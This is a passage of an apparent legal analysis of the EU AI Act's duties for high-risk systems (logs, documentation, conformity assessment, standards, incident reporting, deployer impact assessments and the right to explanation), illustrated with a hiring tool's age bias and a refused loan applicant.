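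Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for products with digital elements, a high-risk AI system that meets that law's conditions also counts as meeting the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act. The 2026 amendment repeats this rule in the AI Act itself to make it more visible.

### Logs, and what they can prove

A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically over its lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* lists three purposes for these logs: identifying situations in which the system may present a risk or has changed substantially, supporting the provider's monitoring after sale, and letting deployers monitor the system in operation. The appliedAI Institute recommends recording inputs, outputs, expected outputs, times and any changes users make. Article 12 itself sets minimum contents only for remote biometric identification,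 where the log must include the period of each use, the reference database, the inputs that led to a match and the people who verified the result.

The age gap appears only when someone compares the scores in many log entries by age, and the company's own correction may have made this harder. Because the company removed the graduation year from the program's inputs, the logs may no longer indicate age, in which case it would need to link them to the original applications. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, which may be too short for an applicant who sues a year later.

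Janssen (2026) argues in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* that a log can satisfy Article 12 and still be useless as evidence of human oversight. Suppose a log shows that the program scored an applicant at 14:02 and sent a rejection at 16:30. Whether a manager could have stepped in depends on who had the authority to override the program that afternoon, and whether that person had a usable way to intervene before the message went out. A plain list of events contains neither fact, even if two and a half hours looks like enough time to intervene.

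Janssen argues that, in general, a record can settle such a question only if it assigns events to the legal category at issue (this person was an authorised overseer) and contains the relation on which the answer depends (the authority was valid at the time, and the person could still intervene). A log that lacks either may give grounds for suspicion but can't establish the fact. Making the log tamper-proof doesn't help, because that only protects what is already in it.

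This is close to a matter of logic and hard to dispute as far as it goes. Janssen does not claim that Article 12 requires the richer record, or that such a record would be sufficient, since someone could fill it in falsely. The criterion also leaves out fairness and discrimination, which are properties of many decisions rather than one event. Its practical importance is less clear, because an investigator might recover the missing facts from staff rosters and interviews. Janssen plans to test whether expert panels do worse with plain logs than with richer records, but has not reported results. A provider could easily add to the log the name of the person on duty and the period in which that person could stop a rejection. Even the minimum log for biometric identification identifies only the verifier and does not show whether that person had time to look.

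### The file for authorities and the manual for users

The provider must complete the technical documentation before the system goes on the market, keep it up to date, and keep it available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page divides the documentation into nine parts, and the age gap belongs in at least four of them. Part 2 covers design choices, trade-offs and the signed test reports, including the metrics used for potentially discriminatory impacts. Part 3 gives the accuracy for specific groups and the foreseeable sources of discrimination. Part 5 describes the risk management system, and part 9 contains the plan for monitoring the system after sale. From these four parts, an inspector should be able to follow the gap from eight points to two and see who signed the tests. The type of conformity assessment determines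 whether anyone outside the company reads the file before the first sale.

The supermarket chain gets the instructions for use, not this file. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the instructions must be concise, complete, correct and comprehensible to deployers. They state the intended purpose, the expected accuracy, the known risks, the measures for human oversight and, where relevant, how to collect and interpret the logs. The provider has to report performance for specific groups only "when appropriate", but the same article requires the instructions to include, without that qualification, any known or foreseeable circumstance of use that may lead to risks to fundamental rights. A company keen to sell would therefore be wrong to leave out a difference of two points. The personnel manager would learn from useful instructions that applicants over 55 score slightly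 too low, and that somebody should read the applications just below the cut-off.

All of this is harder if the company built its program on another firm's language model. For *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into questions for the provider of a hiring tool built this way. In their scenario, a general-purpose model helps to read CVs, score applicants and draw up the shortlist. The provider needs technical information to show that it complies, but the model's developer holds much of it. Punzi and colleagues warn that gaps in this information can also leave the deployer unable to oversee the tool properly.

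In the example, the company could still measure the age gap by running test applications through the program. But it might not be able to tell whether the gap came from its own files or from the model, and so might not know what to correct. The Act requires the two firms to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs. The 2026 amendment made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine. Even with such an agreement, the inner workings of a large model remain hard to understand, including when its developer publishes it openly.

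### Quality management and relief for smaller firms

Under Article 17, the provider must have written policies and procedures for work such as design, testing, data management and incident reporting, and must set out who is responsible for what. For the age gap, these procedures would determine who repeats the test before each new version and who may accept the remaining risk. Without them, the test might never be repeated, especially if the engineer who ran it leaves.

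Small and medium-sized firms may submit simplified technical documentation, and the amendment extended this option to small mid-caps, which have fewer than 750 staff and stay below certain financial limits. According to the European Commission's *Article 11* page, firms that choose this option must use a form that the Commission has to draw up and that notified bodies must accept. The form still covers the elements of Annex IV, and the company must still test for the age gap and reduce it.

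The relief for quality management is narrower. Only small and medium-sized firms without partner or linked enterprises may meet certain elements in a simplified way, and Commission guidelines are to specify which elements. Previously, only microenterprises had this option. Every provider may adapt its quality management to its size, but all must still meet the same required rigour and level of protection.

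### After the sale

Article 72 requires the provider to collect and analyse data on how its system performs in use, following a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. The legislators originally wanted the Commission to impose a template for this plan. They have replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, three months before the duties for hiring systems begin.

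Suppose the supermarket's data show a gap of six points in real use, three times what the company measured after its correction. The company must return to its risk assessment and update the file and the manual. It must also consider whether the gap amounts to a serious incident. It may well do so, because breaches of fundamental rights obligations count and EU law prohibits unjustified age discrimination in hiring.

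The European Commission's *Article 73* page lists the deadlines for reporting incidents. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days if someone has died, and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a "widespread infringement". A widespread infringement covers certain breaches that harm people in several member states, so the two-day limit could apply to a program that disadvantages older applicants across Europe. The provider's first report may be incomplete.

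The report goes to the market surveillance authority where the incident occurred, or to the AI Office for systems under its supervision. According to Freshfields, the Commission's draft guidance uses the deployer's place of business if the exact location is unknown. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, and must tell the national bodies that protect fundamental rights about breaches of those rights. The provider must investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has informed the authorities, it must not alter the system in a way that could obscure the causes of the incident.

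The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) describes the reports partly as an early warning system for harmful patterns. The reports may work better for physical accidents than for discrimination, because people notice when a machine injures someone, while a rejected applicant sees only their own rejection, not the pattern. The reporting period begins only when the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident, so a provider that monitors carelessly will have less to report. Article 72 forbids such carelessness, but an authority would have to discover it before enforcing the rule.

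### Are these duties excessive?

In *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources*, Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues (2026) counted how many of the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 address risks specific to AI. The researchers, all at Siemens and two also at the Technical University of Munich, used the numbering and words such as "shall" to split the articles into single statements, which gave 111 candidate requirements. They removed permissions, duties of the Commission and other statements that impose no requirement of their own, which left 87. Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research sorted each requirement independently, and the final category depended on their votes, weighted by each rater's confidence.

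| Article | Requirements | AI-specific risk | Process | Documentation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 9, risk management | 18 | 0 | 18 | 0 |
| 10, data | 19 | 11 | 7 | 1 |
| 11, technical documentation | 6 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 12, logs | 8 | 0 | 7 | 1 |
| 13, instructions | 16 | 2 | 0 | 14 |
| 14, human oversight | 12 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| 15, accuracy and robustness | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 87 | 27 | 40 | 20 |

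31% of the requirements directly address a risk specific to AI, and the rest concern process or paperwork. The count doesn't show that the rest are mere bureaucracy, because it classes all 18 requirements of Article 9 as process, although they oblige the company to look for risks that no other article mentions. Schnitzer and colleagues also make this point and regard the named risks as a minimum. The count also gives the duty to print the provider's contact details the same weight as the duty to examine data for bias.

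The numbers are also somewhat uncertain. The raters agreed least on which requirements concern AI-specific risks (0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and they all came from the same institution. They worked from the 2024 text, before the amendment moved the rules on sensitive data out of Article 10.

In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, the legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates and demands too much of high-risk systems. The 2026 amendment was supposed to simplify the Act, but Raposo finds its changes "more cosmetic than real" and thinks it mainly gave the EU more time. That is largely correct for the software company, which gets sixteen more months, perhaps a shorter form and a voluntary template, but still has to do almost all the same work. Manufacturers of regulated products may gain more. By August 2027, the Commission must specify where it can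 limit individual AI Act duties because a product safety law already provides equivalent protection.

In recital 37 of the amendment, the European Parliament and Council reply that the requirements address risks inherent to AI, such as bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor robustness and a lack of transparency, and so complement product law without duplicating it. Manufacturers can also build these checks into their existing risk and quality management. This reply is reasonable for a medical device maker, whose existing procedures might not include checking whether a diagnostic program works equally well for all patients. It answers the complaint about volume less well, because a new duty can still take more work than it is worth.

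There is a strong case for making the company look for the age gap before it sells the hiring program, because rejected applicants can't see the pattern in the scores and the duty would duplicate little product safety law. The case for requiring every item in Annex IV is weaker, and nobody yet has the experience with these duties needed to compare their cost with the faults they prevent.

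## Conformity assessment: who checks the system before it is used

Before the software company can sell its ranking program, the program must undergo a conformity assessment, which checks that it meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. For hiring software, the company does this assessment itself, and nobody outside has to read the technical documentation before the first sale. The same is true of most AI systems that judge people, including those that mark exams, score borrowers, assess benefit claims or estimate whether someone will offend.

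Outsiders have a larger role in assessing biometric systems and AI in products such as medical devices.

### Internal control by the provider

The European Commission's *Article 43* page prescribes "internal control" for points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which cover every listed area except biometrics. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control* reproduces the procedure. The provider first verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17. It then checks the technical documentation to assess whether the AI system meets the requirements of Articles 8 to 15. Finally, it verifies that the design process and the monitoring after sale match the documentation.

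At the software company, one employee with a checklist could do this assessment. The employee would read the test reports on the age gap and judge whether the signed decision to accept the remaining two points was sound. Annex VI does not require the employee to repeat any test or to be independent of the team that built the program. The company may hire an outside auditor, but the Act gives such an audit no special legal effect.

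### Biometric systems and notified bodies

Suppose a football club wants to recognise banned fans by comparing faces at the gate with a database, and data protection law allows it. The system's provider may choose internal control only if it has applied in full the relevant harmonised standards, which are European technical standards listed by the Commission in the Official Journal. Common specifications, which the Commission can adopt under Article 41 of the Act if suitable standards are missing, serve the same purpose. If neither exists, or if the provider has applied only part of a standard, the provider must go to a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state to carry out conformity assessments. If the Commission has listed a standard with a restriction, the notified body has to assess only the restricted part.

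The notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation. According to the European Commission's *Annex VII* page, it gets full access to the training and test data when it needs them for this task. It can demand further evidence, and it must run its own tests if the provider's tests do not satisfy it. It may examine the trained model only when all other reasonable means have failed. If the system complies, the notified body issues a certificate, valid for up to four years for systems on the Annex III list. If the system fails because of its training data, the provider must retrain it before applying again. After certification, the notified body audits the provider periodically and may test the system again.

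A notified body could run its own photographs through the club's system and discover whether the system mistakes dark-skinned fans for banned ones more often than it does other fans. The ranking program's age gap is a similar fault, but no notified body will check for it.

The provider may generally choose any notified body with the right designation. But if police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, the market surveillance authority acts as the notified body. The 2026 amendment made the AI Office responsible for assessing systems that it supervises and that need an outside check. These will mostly be biometric systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. The Commission will entrust the work to a notified body, which the developer pays directly.

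A notified body may assess only the types of system that its designation covers. The European Parliament and Council added Annex XIV to the Act to define these types by code. It has eleven codes for regulated products, three for biometric systems and eight for the underlying technology. An organisation that wanted to assess the club's system would apply for AIB 0201 (remote biometric identification) and probably AIH 0204 (systems that process images and video). The technology codes are meant to prevent an organisation that understands lifts but not language models from certifying a lift that uses a language model. AI agents share a code with other "emerging" technologies.

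### AI in regulated products

A company that makes software for finding signs of cancer in X-rays normally already needs a notified body to assess it under medical device law. Article 43(3) adds the AI requirements to that procedure, so the company goes through one assessment instead of two. The amended text of Article 43(3) in the Official Journal applies, although the Commission's page still shows the 2024 wording. The same procedure applies if a medical device also has a use listed in Annex III.

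In *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act*, Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues (2026) mapped the procedures for all these products and found that they differ widely. EU product law mostly draws on eight standard modules, A to H. When legislators combine modules B and C, for instance, a notified body examines the design and the manufacturer then checks for itself that production matches it, but no outsider audits the manufacturer's quality management. Jacobs and colleagues consider this combination inadequate for AI because a system may change as it learns, or behave in ways no one can predict from a single inspection. Safety therefore depends heavily on how the manufacturer monitors the system and responds to problems.

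The original Act left this gap open. The Commission's proposal for the 2026 amendment would have added an assessment of quality management but dropped the rules on examining the AI system's documentation and testing it. Jacobs and colleagues warned that a notified body could then, in some cases, have approved the manufacturer's organisation without examining the AI system. The European Parliament and Council kept both the assessment and the rules in the final text and added the periodic audits, so the amendment, which was meant to simplify the Act, made it stricter on this point.

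Some manufacturers can still assess their products without a notified body. The law on toys, for example, lets a manufacturer assess its own product if it has applied harmonised standards. A manufacturer of a toy with high-risk AI can do this only if it has also applied standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

Medical device law exempts most custom-made devices from outside assessment, even some that carry a high risk. Jacobs and colleagues point out that AI in an exempt device therefore does not count as high-risk under Article 6(1). The amendment did not change this.

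The legislators also tried to prevent a shortage of assessors. Notified bodies for these products may assess compliance with the AI requirements under their existing designation if an authority has already checked that they meet certain conditions in the AI Act, including independence. They must apply for a designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and can often combine this with an application under product law. Recital 18 describes their interim power as lasting 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end before the duties for products begin in August 2028. The article itself only sets a deadline for applying. Since recitals are not binding, a notified body still waiting for a decision that August can probably continue its work, but it would have been better if the legislators had stated this in the article.

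### Three systems compared

| | CV-ranking tool | Face identification at a stadium | Software that reads X-rays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Why it is high-risk | Annex III, employment | Annex III, biometrics | Annex I, medical devices |
| Who checks it | The provider | A notified body; the provider, if it has applied harmonised standards in full and prefers internal control | A notified body |
| Outside access to training data before sale | None required | Full, where the notified body needs it | Full, where the notified body needs it |
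| Later audits by a notified body | None | Periodic, if a notified body certified it | Periodic |
| Registration in the EU's AI database | Yes | Yes | No |
| Duties begin | 2 December 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The differences do not match how much harm an error can do. Missing a tumour is plainly worse than wrongly rejecting a job application. But an applicant whom the same program rejects at five supermarket chains has arguably lost more than a fan whom a steward stops for two minutes to check his ticket.

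### The declaration, the CE marking and the database

Once the assessment is complete, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity (Article 47). By signing, it takes responsibility for the system's compliance, and it must keep the declaration for ten years. It then adds the CE marking, which can be digital for software. If a notified body took part, its identification number appears next to the marking. The ranking program's marking would have no number and would mean only that the company considers its own program compliant, but a personnel manager could easily take it for an outside seal of approval. Jacobs and colleagues note that the marking also does not protect the company against product liability claims.

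Before the sale, the provider must also register itself and the system in the EU database (Article 49). This applies to the uses in Annex III but not to products under Annex I. The entry for the ranking program will include its intended purpose, a basic description of its inputs and logic, the declaration and the instructions for use. An applicant who knows which program the chain uses could look it up and read the instructions, including any warning about older applicants. The test reports will stay in the technical documentation, which is not public. Systems for police, migration and border control go into a non-public section of the database, and member states register critical infrastructure systems nationally.

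### Changes that restart the process

A "substantial modification" requires a new conformity assessment, even if only the current customer continues to use the system. Article 3(23) defines it as a change after the sale that the provider did not plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose.

If the software company planned from the start to retrain its program every year, and documented how it would keep the results within set limits, the retraining needs no new assessment. Replacing the underlying language model would probably require one, because this could change the program's accuracy and the age gap. So would selling the program for promotion decisions. If the supermarket chain made such a change itself, it would become the provider and have to carry out the assessment.

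When a notified body has certified a system, that body decides whether a change requires a new assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. Under internal control, the provider decides whether a change to its own product requires a new assessment. It has some incentive to avoid one by describing future changes broadly at the outset or calling a later change minor, although repeating an internal check should be much cheaper than returning to a notified body.

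### Harmonised standards and their delay

The legislators deliberately kept the high-risk requirements abstract, as *Making digital regulation work* (2025) explains, so whoever assesses a system needs technical standards to measure it against. Under Article 40(1), reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 40 Harmonised Standards and Standardisation Deliverables*, authorities must presume that a system complying with a harmonised standard meets the requirements that standard covers.

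The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes following the standards as shifting the burden of proof to the public authorities. If a provider follows them, an authority has to show that the system still falls short. A provider may comply in another way, but it then has to show that its way is good enough. Few companies will want to give up the advantage of following the standards, so these will probably be close to compulsory in practice, even though the law makes them voluntary.

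In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write the standards by April 2025. In October 2025, the organisations' technical boards asked for a small group of experts already working on the standards to finish six of the most delayed drafts. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) gave the last quarter of 2026 as the target for having the standards available.

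One standard, EN 18286 on quality management, is finished. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication in July 2026. It has had effect as a harmonised standard since 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. In early December, there was no sign that the Commission had listed any others. The standard on risk management was still a draft in May, when CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went to members for comment.

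Even the finished standard, EN 18286, may not give a presumption of conformity for quality management, because Article 40(1) grants that presumption for the requirements in Articles 8 to 15, and quality management is in Article 17. But the 2026 amendment refers to a presumption for both groups of duties, so authorities will probably accept EN 18286 as proof of good quality management. Meeting the standard doesn't prove that a system is accurate or that its training data are representative.

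The delay matters most for the stadium system, whose provider will have to use a notified body if the other standards are not ready by December 2027 and the Commission has not adopted common specifications. The ranking program's provider will check itself either way, but without standards it will have less guidance on what to look for. A delay means more outside checks of biometric systems and less certain self-checks of everything else on the Annex III list.

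### Technical committees and the meaning of fairness

A standard on bias must specify how to measure bias. Suppose the ranking program assesses 100 younger applicants, of whom 50 are suitable for the job, and 100 older ones, of whom 40 are suitable. It shortlists 30 of the younger applicants and 24 of the older ones, all of them suitable. The shortlisting rate is therefore higher for younger applicants (30% against 24%), but suitable applicants in both groups have the same 60% chance of being shortlisted. The program fails a test requiring equal shortlisting rates but passes one requiring equal chances for suitable applicants.

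Engineers can calculate both figures, but choosing between them requires a judgement about what equal treatment means. Deciding who counts as "suitable" is also a judgement, and it may rest on the opinions of the same managers who seldom hired older people. The legislators left these questions open, and a standard that a provider can apply has to settle at least some of them. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius anticipated this in 2021, writing in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that the real rule-making would arguably take place in standardisation.

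According to BSI's *BS EN 18286:2026* (2026), the British edition, EN 18286 already covers consultation on fundamental rights and the estimation of impacts on affected people. The committee that drafts the AI standards, JTC 21, includes experts from industry, academia and civil society, who join through their national standards bodies. But a company can pay an employee to attend years of technical meetings, while a group that represents older workers may struggle to send anyone. The small drafting group of 2025 probably made the work faster, but it also meant that fewer people decided the wording of the most delayed texts.

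The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained about how EU standards for AI were being developed to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU institutions. The group's concerns included undisclosed drafters, unpublished minutes and an imbalance of interests, according to the Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman opens inquiry concerning the development of EU standards for artificial intelligence*.

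In her decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of their standards before approving them. She nevertheless suggested ways for the Commission to encourage more open procedures. Her office announced the decision on 27 November in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*.

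These suggestions do not bind the Commission, and the Ombudswoman has no authority over the private organisations that draft the standards. They still address a real weakness. In 2024, in a case about toy safety, the Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards. However, readers cannot learn from a finished standard who argued for a particular measure of bias or what the committee rejected.

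### The case against self-assessment, and the replies

Smuha and Yeung (2024), in *The European Union's AI Act: Beyond Motherhood and Apple Pie?*, argue that the Act delegates critical regulatory tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight or redress. Internal control is an example, since the provider has the same conflict of interest as when it classifies its own system. Jacobs and colleagues add that Annex VI requires only a one-off assessment, with no equivalent of the later audits in Annex VII. They work for the German Accreditation Body, which accredits assessors and so has a professional interest in outside assessment, but the difference is visible in the text of the two annexes.

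Notified bodies also have conflicts of interest, because the provider chooses and pays them. Some scholars have criticised such contracts. A notified body known for strictness may lose customers, although one that is too lenient risks losing its designation.

Enforcement after the sale deters careless self-assessment only to the extent that firms expect to be caught. Market surveillance authorities can demand the documentation, test the system and impose fines, and a false declaration leaves a signed record of who was responsible. Many ordinary products reach the market on the same terms. But if a small software firm that risks a fine of up to €300,000 expects a 5% chance of getting caught, the expected fine is at most €15,000, which may be less than the cost of a thorough bias study. Lost customers and lawsuits would add to the expected loss, but they also depend on somebody noticing the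 fault.

In recital 125 of the Act, the legislators explained that they limited outside assessment "at least in an initial phase" because existing certifiers had experience with product safety, while many of the risks of AI are of a different kind. If every hiring, credit and benefits system had needed a certificate from the first day, providers might have waited a long time for assessors who were still learning the work. That is a good reason to start gradually, but not to make self-assessment permanent.

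Article 43(6) allows the Commission to extend all or part of the notified body procedure to the other uses in Annex III without a new law. It must consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity. It could require an outside review of the technical documentation for hiring software but leave out the regular audits. Nobody will have experience with mandatory internal control before December 2027. After that, authorities will learn little about how well it works unless they inspect some self-assessed systems that nobody has complained about.

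Outside assessment would help most against a company that never tested for the age gap or that misreported the result. It would help less with a gap that the standard permits, because the notified body would normally apply the same standard as the company.

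## Duties of the organisation using the system, and rights of the people affected

A well-tested system can still harm people if the organisation that buys it enters the wrong data or ignores signs of trouble. The Act therefore imposes separate duties on deployers and gives a few rights to the people they make decisions about.

Suppose a bank starts using a newly released credit-scoring system in March 2028. Elena, who moved to the country two years ago, applies for €12,000 to buy a used car. The system scores her 47 out of 100, below the bank's cut-off of 55, and a loan officer signs the refusal. Credit scoring is on the Annex III list, so the bank is the deployer of a high-risk system.

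### Using and monitoring the system

*Article 26* (European Commission) requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions and to assign competent people to oversee the system. For example, if the instructions limit a credit-scoring system to personal loans, a bank may not use it for mortgages.

The bank must also ensure that the input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose. It would probably breach this duty by entering gross incomes into a system built for net incomes. But Article 26 does not mention accuracy, so if a clerk mistyped Elena's income, she would have to rely on data protection law to have it corrected.

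Deployers must monitor how the system performs. Suppose a bank's approval rate for recent immigrants falls from 40% to 15% within a month, although their finances have not changed. If this gives the bank reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers fundamental rights, it must inform the provider or distributor and the market surveillance authority without undue delay, and suspend its use of the system. After a serious incident, the bank must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authority. If it cannot reach the provider, the provider's reporting rules apply to the bank.

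Banks fulfil the monitoring duty by complying with the internal governance rules in financial services law. This avoids duplicate work, but a bank might satisfy those rules without comparing approval rates between groups of applicants. This exception for banks covers only monitoring, so the duties to suspend the system and report problems presumably remain.

Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Banks must keep these logs with the records already required by financial services law. If the system runs on the provider's servers, the bank may control few of the logs, and only the provider may have a record of a customer's score.

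### Whom the deployer must inform

Before using a high-risk system in the workplace, an employer must inform the workers' representatives and the workers who will be subject to it. The bank would have to do this before introducing software to assess its loan officers for promotion. Article 26 gives the officers no right to refuse, although national employment law may give them more say.

Unlike a private bank, a public authority must register its use of an Annex III system in the EU database, and may not use one that the provider has failed to register.

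Deployers must also inform people when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. This applies to Elena even though a loan officer signed the refusal. Article 26 does not specify what the notice must contain, but Mir (2024), in *The AI Act from the Perspective of Administrative Law*, points to recital 93, under which the notice should give the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation. Two sentences on the application form might be enough, but they would not tell Elena her score or why it was low. A separate directive applies to notices about police systems and lets member states delay, limit or omit the information to protect investigations.

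### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must assess how a system may affect fundamental rights before first using it. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, this duty covers public bodies and private organisations that provide public services, for all Annex III uses except critical infrastructure. It also covers anyone who uses AI to score people's credit or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance.

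| Deployer and use | Assessment required? |
| --- | --- |
| Town ranking applicants for office jobs | Yes, as a public body |
| Supermarket chain ranking applicants for shop-floor jobs | No |
| Bank scoring applicants for personal loans | Yes, because of the use |
| Insurer pricing health insurance | Yes, because of the use |
| Insurer pricing car insurance | No |
| Public water company using AI as a safety component in its supply network | No, critical infrastructure is exempt |

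The town has to do the assessment and the supermarket does not, because public authorities have stronger legal obligations to respect fundamental rights than private employers do. But both could be using the same program with the same fault, so an applicant rejected by the supermarket may not accept this legal difference as a good reason to skip the assessment.

The assessment must describe:

- how the deployer will use the system in its own processes;
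- for how long and how often it will use it;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking into account the provider's information;
- how people will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if the harm occurs, including its internal governance and complaint arrangements.

In a careful assessment, the bank would identify recent immigrants as an affected group, since many have short credit histories that may lower their scores. It could then plan for a loan officer to ask them for payment records from abroad. In a careless assessment, the bank could complete every section of the form but list only "loan applicants" as affected.

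Article 27 does not specify which fundamental rights the impact assessment must examine. *Delivering on the Promise of the Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments* (Lasek-Markey and Hogan, 2025) finds that the Act identifies 23 rights and argues that AI can also affect other rights.

The bank may reuse an earlier assessment in similar cases or rely on one carried out by the provider, but it must update the assessment when something changes. The provider's assessment has limits because the provider does not know where the bank will set its cut-off or how its loan officers will treat borderline scores.

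After the assessment, the bank must report the results to the market surveillance authority on a template that the AI Office must develop. The authority does not have to approve anything, and Article 27 does not prohibit using the system even if the assessment reveals serious risks. The bank does not have to publish the assessment or show it to Elena. Public authorities, however, must enter a summary of the conclusions in the EU database, where anyone can read it unless the system concerns policing, migration or border control.

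According to Mir, the European Parliament's version required deployers to consult the competent authorities and representatives of the people likely to be affected over six weeks, but the final text dropped this. Kastanas and Pavlidis (2025), in *Algorithmic Administration and the EU AI Act*, recommend restoring such participation, along with outside review and publication of the results. Their proposal would address a weakness, because the bank's compliance staff can describe the lending process without help but may not know that newcomers often pay their rent in cash and so leave no record of reliable payment.

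Many deployers already have to carry out a data protection impact assessment, which examines the risks of processing personal data. In the 2024 text, the fundamental rights assessment had to "complement" it where the two overlapped. In 2026, the European Union replaced this with a rule that lets deployers refer to or copy the relevant parts of the data protection assessment, and the template must allow for both. The Commission's page still shows the old wording. The bank therefore needs to describe its lending process only once, but its fundamental rights assessment must still cover all six points. A data protection assessment that concentrates on security and retention periods will contain little about who is refused loans.

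The penalties for skipping the assessment required by Article 27 are uncertain. Article 99(4), which lists the breaches that carry the middle level of fines, includes deployers' duties under Article 26 but not Article 27 or the right to an explanation in Article 86. Member states must set their own penalties for breaches of Articles 27 and 86, except that the AI Office can fine deployers under its supervision for breaching any applicable provision.

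### The right to an explanation

Under Article 86, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. Several conditions apply:

- the deployer took the decision on the basis of output from a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure;
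- the decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way;
- the person considers that this harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

The last condition depends on the person's own view, so Elena does not have to prove discrimination before she can ask for an explanation. The first condition may cause more disputes because Elena, unlike the bank, does not know what the loan officer relied on. If the officer had ignored the score and refused her because she had just lost her job, Article 86 would not apply.

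EU or national law can restrict the right in Article 86, which applies only to the extent that other EU law does not already provide the same right. Data protection law already gives people a right to information about the logic of solely automated decisions, so Article 86 matters most when a person took part in the decision. According to a contribution published by the research programme AlgoSoc, the new right is likely to have limited practical effect because the older right overshadows it and it covers only high-risk systems. This may slightly underestimate the new right, since banks, employers and benefits offices often have an employee sign the decision, and the older right may not cover those cases.

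Mir argues that deployers must give the explanation even if nobody asks for it, because the legislators changed Parliament's "right to request" to a "right to obtain". The wording alone is weak evidence, because data protection law also includes a right to "obtain" access to one's data, and people exercise that right by asking. Elena should therefore ask for the explanation rather than wait for it.

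It is also unclear how much detail the bank owes Elena. The European consumer organisation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), wants explanations that let consumers challenge a decision effectively. "Our system rated your creditworthiness as low" would not be enough for that. "The main factors were your two-year credit history and a missed payment in May" would give her specific facts to check.

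Whether the bank can truthfully give the second answer depends partly on its model. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, distinguishes simple models from complex ones. With a simple model, such as a decision tree, the bank can trace the steps from income and credit history to the result. Nobody can trace a complex model this way, so engineers estimate how much each input contributed. Douglas warns that these estimates may be inaccurate or inconsistent, and concludes that a right to explanation is feasible only with interpretable models.

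That conclusion goes too far for Article 86, which requires an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not a full account of how the model works. The bank could run Elena's application again without the missed payment. If the score rose from 47 to 58, the bank could tell her that the missed payment made the difference between refusal and approval, even if nobody understood how the model produced the scores. That would be true but incomplete, since other changes might also have raised her score above the cut-off. Douglas's warning applies more strongly to a bank that presents an estimate as the actual reason.

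### Whether Article 86 already applies

Guidance written before the 2026 amendment, including the Austrian Sozialministerium's *Enlightenment 4.0 Consumer manual* (2025), gives 2 August 2026 as the date from which people can use Article 86. That date formally still stands, because the amendment postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX.

The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rule that makes Annex III systems high-risk, Article 6(2), is in one of the postponed sections. One can argue that no Annex III system is legally high-risk before 2 December 2027, so nobody can demand an explanation yet. The counterargument is that Article 86 refers directly to the systems "listed in Annex III", and the legislators could have explicitly postponed Article 86 if they had wanted to.

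Even if Article 86 formally covers credit scoring already, a bank that refuses a loan in 2027 probably does not have to explain the decision in practice. The exemption for older systems in Article 111(2) covers deployers as well as providers, and every system in use in 2027 counts as an older system. The duty to notify applicants under Article 26 does not start until December 2027 either, so they might never learn that there was anything to explain.

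The exemption will also continue after the start date. If the bank had kept using an unchanged scoring system from 2026, Elena would have no right under Article 86 in 2028, and the bank would not have to notify her. The exemption for public authorities' older systems ends in 2030.

### Complaints to an authority

Anyone with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the Act can complain to a market surveillance authority under Article 85, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*. The complainant need not be the person affected, so a consumer group could complain about the bank without first finding a rejected applicant. The AI Office can use its investigative powers in response to a complaint about a system it supervises.

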